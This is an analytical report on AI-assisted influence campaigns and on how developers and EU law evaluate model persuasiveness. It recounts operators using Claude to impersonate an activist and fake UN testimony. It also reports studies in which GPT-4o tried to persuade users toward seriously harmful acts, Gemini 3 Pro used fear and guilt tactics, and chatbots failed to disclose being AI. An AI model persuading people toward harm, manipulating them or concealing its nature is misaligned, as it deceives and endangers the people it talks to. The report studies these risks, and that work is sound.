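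This is tailoring on a national scale, but Anthropic found no sign that the material had reached real communities. The platform's own records listed millions of views for one senior official, but the platform also offered artificial views, so that figure is nearly worthless as a measure of audience. Experiments suggest that even accurate tailoring to an individual adds little persuasive effect, and tailoring to a constituency is much less precise.

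The closest match to the argument for concern is a campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. Its operators had Claude impersonate a real activist in live political conversations with that person's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was involved. The operators also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran, and the impersonation accounts sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts.

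In this operation, a model supplied an identity and a conversation, while the operators gathered the personal information needed for tailoring. They also didn't have to find an audience, because they used that of someone people already trusted. Experiments with strangers may therefore underestimate how persuasive this approach could be. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, but the scale is poorly suited to this kind of case because a private conversation can completely convince someone without spreading.

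Nobody has shown that any of the contacts changed their views. They could still have been harmed, because someone was keeping records of what people in a dangerous country said and believed.

The operators also shared an AI agent with a long-term memory, so that different people could produce consistent material without a person directing every session. This partly resembles the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe, but a human committee still had to approve the content. In Bangladesh, one person's software produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines with little supervision, but it worked in fixed batches and did not learn from readers' replies. Neither case involved many agents that talked to their audience and adapted together.

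This offers little reassurance, because none of Anthropic's influence cases involved its most capable models, and agents are improving quickly. An operator who ran such a group well might also be harder to catch.

### Powerful audiences

Some campaigns target a few influential people. Anthropic linked one operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and assumed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. The aim was to make material serving one side in the war in Sudan seem to come from independent witnesses.

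Anthropic is inconsistent about what happened next. In its overview, it refers to testimony delivered in a live session of the Council, but in its account of the case, it says it can't confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience. The difference matters because a small audience of diplomats, if they did hear the speeches, could have had more influence on policy than a widely shared post. Anthropic put the campaign in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms, and explained that a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

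### Did anyone change their mind?

These accounts contain no before-and-after measurements of anyone's beliefs, so any estimate of persuasion has to rely on experiments. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Anthropic matched a Telegram post written with Claude to a published version that had about 2,090 views. GPT-3's propaganda articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points in an experiment. If the post was equally persuasive and every view came from a different person who read all of it, about 400 people would have changed their answer to a survey question. The true number is probably much lower, because people who follow a pro-Russian channel are likely to agree with it already.

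The schools in Peru may be better evidence of influence, since some of them reportedly held the events and sent back photographs. But the photographs are known only from the operators' own reports, and Lautman notes that the operators sometimes exaggerated their successes or took credit for things they hadn't caused. They wrote the reports for their superiors, who presumably decided whether the work continued.

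Developers are badly placed to fill this gap. They can see what an operator asks a model to write, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens once a campaign goes live. For that, it depends on public reporting and on what other companies share.

Each developer also sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic also linked the Central African operator to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence network. The "Dark Clark" operators showed a particular interest in Politology, but OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind "Dark Clark". If it was, each company had seen part of the same organisation's work.

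An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with any developer. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models, and finds it ironic that the June campaigns used ChatGPT. The operators behind those campaigns may be unrepresentative because they used ChatGPT.

Developers can't always recognise a campaign, even on their own platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An operator who makes only such requests may never attract attention.

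These gaps bias the evidence in different directions. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, which probably makes them more sophisticated than the average campaign. Stopping a campaign early makes it look less effective than it might have become. The most careful operators may be missing from the evidence. The table's nine low ratings out of twelve therefore do not mean that three-quarters of all AI-assisted campaigns fail.

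Social media companies could produce better evidence of a campaign's effects. After removing a fake network, a platform could identify who had seen its posts and survey them alongside similar people who had not, much as researchers did with the Internet Research Agency's Twitter audience. Exposure to the posts would not be randomly assigned, but the survey would at least include people the campaign had reached.

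## How developers and regulators judge the risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge the danger from tests, because a survey of people a campaign has already reached would come too late. Somebody also has to decide how much persuasion would be too much.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out one such procedure. Google works out how people could use a model to do severe harm, and defines the ability they would need from it as a "critical capability level". It tests each new leading model before the first public release. It also sets an alert threshold, which should give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the critical level. If it has reached the critical level, Google adds safeguards and releases the model only after an internal body accepts a written case that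 the remaining risk is tolerable.

This leaves Google a lot of discretion. If the experts conclude that a model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. It may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case one more release adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses it, models could become steadily more persuasive without any one release seeming to add much risk.

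### Ratings and simulated people

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test uses posts from the Reddit forum of the same name. Human raters compare a model's replies to these posts with replies written by people. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, note that such tests cost less and carry less risk than live persuasion, but lose its personal side because the raters are not the people who posted the opinions.

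The result is a percentile, such as the 78th for GPT-4o. Like other ratings, it doesn't show how many people would change their minds. It also depends on the human replies the model is compared with. Only about 3% of human replies on the forum win a delta, so a model can beat most of them without being very persuasive. Once a model beats nearly all of them, the test can't show whether its successor is more persuasive.

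OpenAI has also tested models on each other. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a keyword. These tests need no human participants, so a developer can repeat them often and cheaply. But they measure how models respond to persuasion, not how people do, and Kowal and colleagues point out that many researchers dispute whether models are good substitutes for people.

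A simulated recipient can even distort how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue for seriously harmful acts, it refused 28% of the time if another copy of GPT-4o played the recipient and 19% if Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A developer can't correct for this by adjusting every result by the same amount, because the size of the error may depend on the model and the subject. The developer would have to run the same test with real people on subjects where that is safe.

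### Google DeepMind's human trials

The trials by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 real people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side. In one version, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants this at the end.

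In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet there was no detectable difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although that analysis was exploratory. Counting tactics is therefore a way to describe a model's behavior, but it can't replace measuring the effect on people.

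The model did best on investments and worst on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the cards were unusually effective in the health experiments, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Because the cards were persuasive, the trials measure how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material, and they probably understate its effect compared with no persuasion.

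The main measures also do not reflect how far people moved. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as switching sides, while someone who goes from 10 to 45 does not.

Human trials are expensive, and their results may not hold in other places. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Researchers also can't ethically cause severe harm, so they have to infer its risk from experiments with small bonuses and fictitious petitions.

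### Will a model try at all?

Kowal and colleagues measured whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. Their test covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to terrorism and mass murder. The model under test talks to a simulated person who disagrees, and another model judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade. A run takes about ten minutes for a model accessed through a company's API.

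GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with seriously harmful acts, but tried to persuade someone to commit such acts in 59 of 100 conversations. Its safeguards against giving instructions evidently did not prevent it from encouraging the acts. The model used to judge the conversations agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time, but it was poor at grading how hard a model tried to persuade, so the test records only whether it tried.

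*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the seriously harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them. Gemini's rate was about 90% when it was set to reason briefly and about 25% when it was set to reason at length, so a single figure for a model can be badly misleading.

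A low score is reassuring about recruitment for terrorism, but it has little bearing on most influence campaigns. Every model in the 2025 study would argue for harmless opinions, as it should. An operator who wants forty invented shopkeepers to praise a tram can request forty harmless texts and deceive readers by signing them with invented names. Refusals of false claims, like GPT-5.2's on conspiracy theories, don't solve this problem either.

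### How Google cleared Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how such tests informed a release decision. In a trial with 610 people in the UK, Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than cards on most measures. It was not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used manipulative tactics more often. Google found that the results did not come near the alert threshold and released the model.

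Kowal and colleagues object that the trial was too small. The odds of a change in belief were roughly twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with the other model, but the uncertainty was so large that even this difference was not statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro really is more persuasive.

A rough calculation supports the complaint about sample size. Suppose each model had 421 people in its chatbot group and 189 in its control group, half of each group started out opposed, and 30% of those switched sides. The odds ratio for one model would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, and the comparison between the two models by a factor of about 2.1. A true doubling of the odds ratio from one model to the next could easily go undetected. Google's decision could still be right, because a model can be twice as persuasive as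 its predecessor and remain below the alert threshold. Outsiders can't check this because the report doesn't give the threshold.

The report also describes outside testers who sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful responses. That seems to conflict with Gemini's near-total compliance in the test by Kowal and colleagues. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, since GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on whether a request was for help or for persuasion.

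### Three companies, three policies

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI graded the risk of persuasion from "low" to "critical", alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's rules did not allow it to release a model rated above "medium". In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks only risks that meet five criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, they must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

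According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached "medium", one grade below the level that would have blocked their release. The timing of the update looks convenient for OpenAI, but it doesn't establish a motive. Persuasion also fits the new criteria badly, since people can return to their earlier opinions and nobody has a good way to judge how large a shift in survey answers would amount to severe harm.

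The risk reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation", but sets no levels for them, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its account bans partly support this, because a campaign's purpose often shows only in how someone uses a model. But monitoring doesn't cover a model that runs on an operator's own computer.

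By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering powerful models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft for such models, arguing that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

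Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but none for persuading the public. Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophic risks and addresses other harms through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society. It has measured persuasion since at least 2024, but no score would require it to act under this policy.

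| Company | Current policy | Threshold for persuasion | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Named risk without levels | None |
| Google | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | One exploratory level | None |
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | None | None |

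### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The Act doesn't limit how persuasive a system may be, and the ban applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release should cover more than harmful outcomes, because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and because developers can observe a model's behaviour before they can observe any harm.

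Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Audits have found that many models don't reliably disclose this even when asked. AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception suits newspapers, but a front organisation with a named editor might also try to use it.

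Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, lists harmful manipulation among the code's four main risks. The code appears to leave developers considerable freedom in handling this risk, since OpenAI says its framework meets the code but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

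| Rule | Start date in the Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |

All three dates have passed, but a covert operator is unlikely to obey a labelling rule, so in practice these duties mostly bind companies that regulators can find.

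### Would a 5-point lead over experts cross a line?

Suppose a developer finds that its new model moves people's policy views 5 percentage points further than expert humans do. AIs had about the same lead over debaters and canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

None of the published thresholds includes a number that a 5-point change on an attitude scale could exceed. OpenAI's first framework would have required a grade, but its current ones don't. Its legal framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as examples of severe harm, and attitude points can't sensibly be converted into either. Anthropic's policy has nothing to compare the result with.

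The result would count as evidence at Google but wouldn't be enough, because a slider that records opinions on ten policies covers only part of what Google requires. Its definition calls for substantial changes in both belief and behaviour, in high-stakes situations, and severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

When the comparison is with a world without generative AI, the number of conversations also matters. Suppose canvassers could hold 20,000 conversations in a campaign and move people 7 points each, while a chatbot could hold 200,000 and move people 12. The canvassers' total is 140,000 points and the chatbot's is 2.4 million, about 17 times as much. The chatbot is 1.7 times as persuasive per conversation and holds 10 times as many conversations. These numbers are invented, and finding 200,000 willing people would be hard. But a threshold based only on how much more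 persuasive a model is than experts could miss most of the danger, because a chatbot that only matched the canvassers in each conversation would still have ten times their total effect if it held 200,000 conversations.

Under EU law, the 5 points would matter mainly as evidence for a risk assessment. A chatbot that gained them through honest argument would not break the ban on manipulation, while a much less persuasive chatbot could break it by deceiving one person out of their savings.
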